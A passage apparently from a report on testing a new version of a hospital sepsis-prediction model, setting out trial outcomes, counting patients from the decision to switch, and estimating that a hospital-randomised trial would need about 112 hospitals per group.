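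| Do patients do better? | Deaths within 30 days among patients with sepsis, and unnecessary antibiotics among those without it |

The researchers should count patients from the day each hospital decides to replace the old model, even if the new one is not yet running. Any deaths caused by slow testing would then count against the guidance.

The trial would have to be large. About 12% of the sepsis patients in the study by Wong and colleagues died within 30 days. Detecting a fall to 11% would take roughly 16,000 patients in each group if researchers could randomise patients individually. Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so randomising hospitals instead could easily require 3.5 times as many, or 56,000 in each group. If each hospital treats 500 sepsis patients a year, that means about 112 hospitals in each group for a year. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were already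 using the second version of the model, so finding enough hospitals should be possible if those still using the first version switch soon and some of them agree to take part.
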